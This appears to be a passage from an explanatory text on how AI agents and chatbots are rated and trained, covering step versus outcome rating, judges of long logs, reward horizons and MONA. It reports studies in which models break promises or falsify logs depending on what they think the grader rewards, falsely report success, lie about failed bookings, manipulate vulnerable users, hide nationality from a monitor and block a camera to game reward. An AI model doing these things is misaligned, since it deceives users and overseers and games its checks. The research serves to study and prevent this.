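A model may also learn to adjust its honesty to what it believes about the rater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. Some believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organization's leaders demanded honesty, and others believed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders demanded that the task be finished. The researchers then tested whether the copies would break an explicit promise.

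They did this with a version from early in reinforcement learning and one from later. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. The gap was much larger in the later version, which broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern.

These results suggest that further training made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. The experiment varied what the model thought the grader wanted, but not how much it thought the grader could see. A model that has learned to care about the grader's verdict might also behave differently when it expects no one to look, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

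### Training with a judge that sees the whole attempt

Li and colleagues tried to remove the reward for hiding things. In their method, the agent still earns its usual reward from an evaluator that sees only part of its work, mainly the final result. A second model, called the monitor, reads the full trajectory and looks for deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's accusation against the record, and the agent's reward becomes:

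reward = R_obs − λ × V

R_obs is the usual reward, V is the verifier's score and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The monitor receives a positive score for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and a negative score for making a false accusation or missing a deception. This scoring encourages a thorough search but discourages inventing problems.

The penalty for deceiving must exceed what the agent gains by it. In the first CUDA example, hiding an error gains 3.8, so showing the error would be the better choice if each hidden failure carried a penalty above 3.8. If the monitor caught only half of the hidden failures, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 7.6.

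Li and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty leads to honest behavior in their idealized game, even with an imperfect verifier. The verifier's average error on any case must be less than half the score for a correct accusation, because otherwise a false accusation could earn the monitor more than an accurate report.

They trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on role-playing, answering questions by searching, and shopping on a simulated website. Their method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative did. It also raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in the search task and 39.8% in the shopping task. The improvement persisted when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent.

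The results support checking the agent's actions as well as its final answer, but they don't measure how much of the benefit came from seeing more of the agent's work. Some of the competing methods also used monitors, and the new method's monitor kept learning during training, so it could adapt as the agent found new ways to deceive.

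## Should long agent tasks be rated by result, by step or as a whole?

An AI agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions on a long task, and a rater can judge the finished work, each action or the whole record. Suppose an online shop's owner asks two coding agents to add a student discount. One adds it to the function that calculates prices. The other copies that function, puts the discount in the copy and has the shop use the copy for students. Both versions charge the right prices and pass every test. When the sales tax changes six months later, a programmer updates the original function but overlooks the copy, and students pay the wrong tax.

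| What the rater sees | What it reveals about the copied function |
|---|---|
| Test results | Nothing, since both versions pass |
| Each action as it happens | The copying, before it has caused any trouble |
| Full log | The copying, somewhere among everything else the agent did and wrote |
| Digest of the log | The copying, if the digest mentions it |
| Full log and later work | The copying and the wrong prices it led to |

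A rater who misses a hidden error lacks information about what the agent did. Here, a rater who follows the agent's actions can see the copying but has to recognize that it matters.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Much of the early evidence on rating results and steps comes from mathematics, where both are fairly easy to check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often people found a faulty step in a solution whose answer was right.

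| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on step ratings | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems produced almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one that learned only from results reached more of its right answers by faulty reasoning. A developer who checked only answers would have missed this difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the first system, the share of faulty solutions was 8% if both raters had to find a mistake and 32% if one was enough.

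The third row shows that rating results can also improve the steps. Its reward model was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's step ratings than with whether the final answers were right. It may be easier to predict a wrong answer by spotting a mistake than by solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other kinds of problem. When they combined this reward model with imitation, the system did about as well as the one in the last row, with 12.7% wrong answers and faulty steps in 3.4% of right ones.

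The people who rated steps had a correct solution in front of them, which a rater of agents usually lacks. They used it to mark the first step that contained a major mistake, including any step that would have to be undone before the solver could reach the right answer.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and found that a reward model trained on human ratings of each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on results. Other researchers have since replaced the human raters with an automatic estimate. They continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it ends in the right answer, much as *CollabLLM* scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. Researchers have also built reward models that score a web agent's possible next actions.

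A step in a school math problem is usually right or wrong as soon as someone writes it down. But copying the pricing function is a poor choice because it probably won't suit what the shop needs later, and a step rater has to judge it before those needs are known.

### Judging a step before its results are known

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, measured how well language models judge such bets. Their test, Taste-Bench, consists of 502 points at which an agent's work could have gone in two directions, one of which turned out better. Of these, 390 come from software tasks and 112 from machine-learning research. The model being tested reads the task, the agent's work up to that point and a neutral description of each direction, but none of the later work.

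Some of these forks come from two attempts at the same task that began in equivalent ways and then diverged, with one ending better than the other. The rest come from single attempts in which an agent failed with one approach and then succeeded with another.

In one case, an agent had to make a documentation tool print a placeholder when information was missing. It could add the placeholder either where the tool assembles its output or in the helper functions that supply the text. The agent chose the helper functions, and 3 of 28 tests failed because they checked for the functions' original return values. It then moved the placeholder to where the tool assembles its output, and all 28 passed.

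GPT-5.6 Sol searched the logs for forks to use as questions, and four other models checked them. Pan and colleagues dropped a question if all four could pick the better direction from the wording of the options alone. They kept the rest only if all four agreed with the label after reading the full record, including the outcome. About one in nine of the 4,657 candidate forks passed.

Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first option would score 0%. The best of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two subjects. The test did not include the strongest models now available.

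GPT-5.5 then sorted the questions by how much someone at the fork would need to see before the better direction became clear.

| When the better direction becomes clear | Questions | Mean accuracy of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints in the earlier work are enough | 219 | 42.9% |
| After the next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| After more work, such as a completed test | 69 | 21.0% |

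When the answer depended on work still to come, the models did no better than guessing. More reasoning didn't help overall. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, accuracy fell 0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose 2.2 points for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both within the margin of error. The models already reasoned longest about the questions in the bottom row. Luna did improve on the research questions, from 43.8% to 54.5%, so extra reasoning may help some models in some fields.

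The decline in accuracy may partly reflect how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions. It had the right answers, and when it couldn't find a reason for one, it may have assumed that the reason depended on later events. Those questions would then be hard for other models too. The groups also contain different kinds of question. Comparisons of two software attempts, the easiest kind for the models, make up 72 of the 158 questions in the first group but only 3 of the 69 in the last. Still, all 14 models scored much lower on the last group than on the first.

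The labels look sound. Two people reviewed 100 questions, 30 of which the filters had rejected, and read summaries of how each direction had turned out. They stated a preference in 172 of their 200 judgments and agreed with the label in 170 of those, or 98.8%. In the other 28, they saw no clear winner or thought the choice didn't explain the outcome. The reviewers also chose a direction before seeing the outcomes, but the published agreement figures cover only their later verdicts, so they don't measure how much better people are than models at judging a step without hindsight.

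Taste-Bench tested models on choosing a direction, and nobody used their answers to train an agent. But a model that rates each action as it happens has to make the same choice with the same information. If it picks the better direction only half the time, the better and worse directions earn the same reward on average, and the agent learns nothing from the steps whose effects take longest to appear. If the rater's mistakes tend to favor one kind of action, such as quick fixes, training will strengthen that preference.

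Human raters might do better, especially programmers who know the code, or worse if they have only a minute for each step. Even Taste-Bench covers nothing after the end of an attempt, and the shop's trouble began six months later.

The model that completes the most tasks isn't necessarily a good step rater. Across 11 models, scores on Taste-Bench correlated only moderately (0.63) with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. The top four models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 4 points of one another on that test, but their Taste-Bench scores spanned 10.7 points.

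### Training on hindsight labels

A developer can also use hindsight to train a better judge. Pan and colleagues took two copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. They told one copy, the teacher, which direction had turned out better in each software question, and it wrote out its reasoning for that direction. The other copy, the student, learned to produce the same reasoning without seeing the answer. The researchers then adjusted the student's final choices using the labels directly.

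On tasks it hadn't trained on, the student got 47.9% of questions right in both orders, up from 30.0% before training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9% on the same questions. The student had also memorized a good deal of its training data. Counting each order separately, it scored 93% on the questions it had trained on and 62% on new ones.

The team then used the student as an adviser to another copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which attempted 41 software tasks that the student hadn't trained on.

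| Advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The student's choice at each fork | 33.7% |
| The correct choice at each fork | 39.0% |

This kind of advice was unusually helpful because the forks came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so each note described a decision the agent was likely to face and two ways to handle it. The comparison also didn't include advice from the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training the adviser.

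The judgment results are more informative about step ratings because they suggest that a judge can learn from outcomes and apply some of what it learned to new work before the outcome is known. The next test would be to train an agent using such a judge's step ratings as the reward and see whether the agent makes better decisions on its own.

### Raters who read the whole log

A rater who waits until the end and reads everything doesn't have to predict how the attempt will finish. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites, such as shopping or posting in a forum. They read the agent's actions and reasoning alongside screenshots. For each attempt, they recorded whether it had succeeded, whether it might have caused unwanted side effects and whether the agent had kept repeating the same actions. On a sample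 that two experts reviewed, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

The researchers compared these verdicts with two cheaper kinds of rating. The websites' automatic checks, which test only for a specified result, missed 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. One check rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name. Such checks can change which agent looks better. On one set of tasks, the experts judged that a GPT-4o agent succeeded 42% of the time and a Qwen2.5-VL agent 33%, while the automatic checks gave GPT-4o 26% and Qwen2.5-VL 30%.

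Model judges made the opposite mistake of approving failed attempts. Even the best judge was wrong about 30% of the attempts it approved, so a developer who trained an agent on approved attempts would be teaching it from many failures. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well be more accurate.

The judges' errors show why a longer record isn't always more revealing. The log included the agent's own account of its work, which judges tended to believe. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. In another, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the wrong item but described it as the right one, and a judge that couldn't see the page accepted the description.

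Lù and colleagues also varied what information about the final web page they gave a small judge model, GPT-4o mini. They always included the agent's actions and reasoning.

| What the judge saw of the final page | Approved attempts that had succeeded | Side effects it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| A text outline of the page | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| A screenshot | 64.5% | 31.9% |
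| Both | 62.1% | 31.9% |

The middle column varies little, but the last column varies much more because the judge missed most side effects once it could see a picture of the result. At least 92% of its side-effect warnings were false in every version, so it was never reliable. An agent that bought the right product and three others could easily escape a penalty from such a judge, even though the log recorded every purchase.

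### Long logs and good first impressions

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether comparing two logs is easier than judging one. It uses Plan-RewardBench, a collection of 1,171 pairs of attempts by agents that use software tools. The worse attempt in each pair contains a fault such as an invented tool result, an outdated plan or a late refusal of a harmful request. The researchers matched the pairs for length and format as far as they could, so that a judge couldn't simply prefer the longer or tidier log.

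The best judge, Qwen-Plus, picked the better attempt 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. No judge did well on every type of task. GPT-5 scored highest on refusals of harmful requests, at 85%, but scored only 46% on the hardest planning tasks.

Accuracy was fairly stable at lengths up to about 4,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that read both logs together, probably because they had twice as much to read. It fell more gradually for reward models that scored each log separately.

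Some errors would be especially harmful if a developer used these judges to train an agent. Judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a log when the earlier steps had gone well. A rater who saw only the final step wouldn't have been distracted by the earlier ones. Judges also preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to those that simply answered, so an agent trained on their verdicts could learn to look busy. They also rewarded agents for repeating a failed command unchanged and for completing a plan the user had since revised.

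Panels of three models labeled this benchmark, and people checked a sample. Two annotators chose between the attempts in 291 pairs, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals. This suggests that people can compare such logs fairly consistently, but it doesn't show how often the annotators agreed with the models' labels.

Splitting a long log into pieces can help a judge that loses track of it. In *VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents order food, book restaurants and arrange travel for simulated users, which typically takes more than 60 turns. A judge model reads ten turns at a time, with two turns of overlap, and carries forward a checklist that people wrote for the task, with items such as "the restaurant is within 500 meters." The researchers used kappa to measure how well the judge's verdicts agreed with human labels for one agent's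 attempts.

| What the judge read | With a checklist | Without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Ten turns at a time | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| The full log at once | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Reading in pieces helped the judge, but the checklist helped far more. Without the checklist, the judge passed 82% to 91% of the attempts, when only about 20% deserved to pass. The only judge tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models that handle long texts better may gain less from reading in pieces.

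A checklist covers only requirements that someone thought of in advance. The shop owner would list the right price for students, but probably wouldn't think to forbid a second copy of the pricing function.

Dividing a log also has a weakness of narrow slices, because an agent can behave sensibly in each piece and still deliver the wrong thing. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines scores for the pieces with a separate score for the final decision. Its simulated users have habits that an agent must learn from past conversations. One user drinks strong coffee in the morning but can tolerate only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. The user asks the agent to order a coffee for a meeting without saying when the meeting is. The agent can earn credit in the scores for the pieces by asking about the time, but its final score depends on whether it orders the right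 coffee.

### When the results are tied

Another limitation of rating results is that many attempts get the same rating. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared AI systems on five families of tasks, including software engineering, office work and text adventures. When only success counted, two systems tied on about 75% of the tasks, because both succeeded or both failed. Giving credit for partial progress reduced the ties to about 50%. Preferences based on both the amount and speed of progress reduced them to about 35%.

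No rater expressed these preferences. Diaz calculated them from recorded progress and the number of steps, on the principle that reaching the same point sooner is better. The result depends on how the formula weighs early and late progress. Suppose agent A completes three quarters of a task by step 4 and the rest by step 20, while agent B reaches those points at steps 8 and 12. One of the measures looks first at who finishes sooner and prefers B. Another compares the two at every level of progress and weights each stretch by its size:

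0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

Here +1 means that A got there first and −1 that B did, so the positive total favors A.

Diaz proposes these measures for testing systems, but ties matter in training too. GRPO, described earlier, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, so no attempt gets credit when all of them score the same. Once an agent passes the tests every time, a reward based only on those tests can't teach it to write code that is easier to maintain.

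Breaking ties by speed would let the algorithm learn from attempts that otherwise score the same, but it could teach the wrong behavior, because the faster attempt may not be better in the ways the user cares about. If copying the pricing function took fewer steps than changing it carefully, the attempt that copied it would be rated higher.

### Edits that users accept

Coding tools offer another source of ratings, because they can record whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described in 2025 how it trains its autocomplete model on these decisions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

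0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor reported that the trained model made fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a larger share of them.

These raters know their own code and have a stake in it, which gives them an advantage over a contractor reading a stranger's log. Acceptance is also a reasonable measure for autocomplete, where the user wants a few lines and can check them quickly. For a longer change, acceptance is closer to a thumbs-up, because the programmer decides when the edit appears, perhaps after running the tests, and faces the same uncertainty as the models at the forks in Taste-Bench.

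A company could count only edits that are still in the program a month later. That would exclude code the programmer soon regretted, but it would still reward the copied pricing function, which nobody had a reason to edit until the tax changed.

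## Can rewarding longer stretches of behavior create new dangers?

When training counts reward over a whole conversation, a chatbot can learn to ask a question now that leads to a better answer later. It can also learn to change the user, for example by making them easier to please when later rewards come from their ratings.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot the first chapter of a novel and rates every reply. If the chatbot responds with a candid critique, the user rates it 1.0 and each of the next four replies 1.0. If it responds with flattery, the user half suspects it and rates it only 0.8. But the praise makes the user more inclined to like what follows, so the next four replies get 1.3 each.

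| First reply | Rating now | Each of four later ratings | Total over one turn | Total over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Training favors flattery over candor if it counts five turns instead of one. Flattery earns 0.2 less than candor on the first turn but 0.3 more on each later turn, so its total is already higher after two turns (2.1 versus 2.0). Discounting later rewards prevents this only if the discount is steep, since over five turns flattery still earns more at any discount factor above about 0.41.

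The user reads the same messages and gives the same ratings either way, so only the optimization horizon changes. Widening the slice would be a separate change, such as showing the full exchange to an editor who had not been flattered and might rate the praise lower.

Other ratings would reverse the result. Suppose the user rates the first flattering reply 1.2, then tires of the flattery and rates each later one 0.9. Flattery then scores higher over one turn (1.2 versus 1.0) but lower over five (4.8 versus 5.0). Whether a longer horizon helps depends on how people's ratings change after the AI has influenced them.

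The evidence on that is thin. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants outside the control group discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. They felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other ratings, such as how people felt afterward, stayed level or fell slightly. In the month-long study of warm and cold chatbots described earlier, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank. People also found Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot more helpful throughout, so even rewarding single replies would have favored it.

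A longer horizon can also reward a chatbot for prolonging a conversation, since every extra turn with a positive rating adds to the total. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This may be because people who were already attached to the chatbot talked longer. But an algorithm that credits whatever appears in high-scoring conversations could still reinforce the romantic messages.

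### When an AI can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a general theory of this problem. Standard theory gives a person one fixed reward function. Theirs gives the person a different function, R_θ, for each cognitive state θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. If people judge each step in the state they are in at the time, training maximizes:

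U = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + R_θ2(step 2) + …

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him the first one gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that gives +100. The total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting Bob produces a positive total only if the system is rewarded over more than two steps. Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterward he wants it always to show them.

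Carroll and colleagues prove a result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states, actions have predictable effects, and the person can't change back after moving from the first state to the second. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain recurs at every step, so it eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward.

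A longer horizon also gives an AI time for influence that takes many steps, such as teaching a difficult idea or wearing someone down. But it can also make the AI's training account for the later drawbacks of that influence. For example, clickbait attracts attention at first but erodes trust over time, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. The researchers conclude that changing the horizon won't reliably remove every incentive to influence people.

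They therefore asked whose judgment training should count, and compared eight answers.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that the changed person approves of |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop beyond that |
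| The person at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person at each step, with a horizon of one step | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| One version of the person that the developer considers right | Requires the developer to decide which version that is |
| Every possible version, all of whom must like the result at least as well as inaction | May allow only inaction |

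A user who rates a whole conversation at its end judges it with whatever views the conversation has left them. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. When ratings are made this way, converting Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob approves. Showing users more of the conversation doesn't solve this if the conversation has changed how they judge it.

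Relying on people's original wishes can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

Not all influence is harmful, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence without banning it. A developer would compare the user's preferences with those the user would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor, and cap both the total difference and the shift at any one step. The developer would still have to choose the baseline and measure the preferences.

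### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding a chatbot for users' approval leads it to manipulate them. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made the best-rated behavior more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and the updated chatbot then held new conversations.

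| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Travel booking, where the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it, which raised later ratings | To leave out the risks |
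| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The smoking example most resembles the case of the flattered novelist, because the chatbot's advice changes the user's experience and therefore later ratings.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these vulnerable users rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes. The rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while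 giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to target vulnerable users when the notes didn't call them gullible.

A sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50). The reviewer would have to read 149 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Standard tests also miss the behavior if their prompts lack the cues that trigger it. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

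A chatbot can target users more easily than contractors, because it has a user's messages and stored history but usually has no information about the contractor who will rate its reply.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the total. It also improved scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the judge to detect as harmful. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline cases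 that got through.

No real users took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding users' approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that longer horizons make it worse.

There is evidence that real people can approve of an adviser that misleads them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

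### Short horizon, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that the rater should look far ahead while the training algorithm looks only one step ahead. The initials stand for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns:

reward = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer, who may be a person or an AI, can take as long as necessary to make this estimate but must not see what the action led to.

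In the novel example, an overseer might add 0.5 for the critique, because it will help the writer improve, and add nothing for the flattery. The totals are then 1.5 and 0.8. The calculation leaves out the later ratings of 1.3, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising them.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more actions to earn an undeserved reward that no single action could earn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later situations or rewards. The agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the present action, so MONA does not prevent flattering replies that the rater likes immediately.

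The team tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards, and only the horizon differed. In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but none for testing the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

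In the loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's didn't.

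In the third setting, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it recorded a box going in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. Agents trained with MONA pushed in only one box.

The researchers designed these tasks to allow cheating over several steps, and two of the tasks had only two steps. They also built an auction, expecting ordinary training to teach agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents didn't settle on collusion under either method, so that test was inconclusive.

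### How much of the future can the overseer see?

MONA can fail if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. Although the horizon was still one step, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

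Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against hindsight feedback for very capable systems. The hindsight shopping experiment described earlier may be less exposed to this problem because a chatbot can't change a television's resolution by describing it differently. The risk is greater if the outcome is the user's own satisfaction, which the chatbot can influence directly.

Withholding outcomes can also lead an overseer to reject good actions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's forecasts are ideal, but real overseers don't make ideal forecasts. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of that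 time, except perhaps where a developer couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They also acknowledge that, although MONA doesn't reward long-term aims, a model might still pursue ones it acquired in some other way.

Later work has not settled how well MONA performs with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original team's released data, not new training runs, to confirm that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time on the box task and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have trained too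 little to learn either the task or the cheating. The learned overseer was also trained on examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody knows what the cheating looks like.

Other researchers worry more about training that doesn't look far enough ahead. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favor agreement and smooth conversation over long-term well-being. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference data that follow users over longer periods. MONA answers this concern only if its overseer can forecast, and the models tested on Taste-Bench did no better than guessing when the answer depended on later work. An overseer that forecasts this poorly might approve the copied pricing function from the previous section, and a MONA agent would learn nothing from the resulting tax error six months later.

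Farquhar and colleagues varied both the horizon and the quality of the forecasts in the box task. With perfect forecasts, a horizon of one step was enough. As they added errors to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without cheating. That range would be harder to find in a real system, because developers would need a reliable way to recognize the cheating.

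Which danger is greater depends on how easily the AI can corrupt the later reward. As an invented example, suppose an overseer predicts which of two actions is better and is right 60% of the time. The measured outcome identifies the better action 90% of the time if the AI hasn't tampered with the measurement, and never if it has. The measured outcome is then more reliable than the overseer as long as the AI tampers in less than a third of cases, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. But an AI can get better at tampering during training, so an outcome measure that works at the start may later become less reliable than the overseer's mediocre predictions.

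If someone else wrote a coding agent's tests and the agent can't alter them, poor forecasting is usually a greater concern than corruption of the measure, so training can safely count more of the outcome. If the agent writes its own tests, or if a companion chatbot's reward depends on its user's affection, the danger of corrupting the measure is greater and a short horizon makes more sense. It also matters whether a mistake is easy to undo. An overseer who approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back on the next step, but one who approves bad advice about quitting a job may not get a chance to correct it.

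Career advice combines both problems, because the overseer can't predict the job market and the chatbot can influence how satisfied the user says they are. To reward good results, a developer would need evidence the chatbot can't influence just by convincing the user that its advice was good, such as whether the user is behind on rent.

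## How can raters be helped to judge more than they can read?

A wider slice of behavior helps a rater only if they have time to read it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that their contractors needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens, or 240 tokens a minute. At that speed, it takes half a working day to read a long agent log and a full working day to read a month of chats.

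| Material | Assumed length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent log | 59 actions, 1,000 tokens each with their output | 4.1 hours |
| One user's chats for a month | 10 exchanges a day for 30 days, 400 tokens each | 8.3 hours |

The 59 actions are the median in a large collection of real coding sessions analyzed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026). The 1,000 tokens and the 10 exchanges are guesses. The 400 tokens are close to the average length of a question and answer in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

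Checking a reply takes far longer than reading it. McAleese's contractors typically spent 50 minutes reviewing one short piece of code. At that pace, reviewing 300 replies would take 250 hours. Model raters read faster, but several did worse than chance on very long logs (see the section on agent tasks).

### Judging a book in pieces

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly fiction, using contractors who didn't have to read the books. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after four rounds. Contractors compared alternative summaries at each level, and their choices trained a reward model. A set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, while reading a book took more than 12 hours.

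To test the result, two people read each of 40 recent books in full and rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but the model's average score was well below that of summaries written by people.

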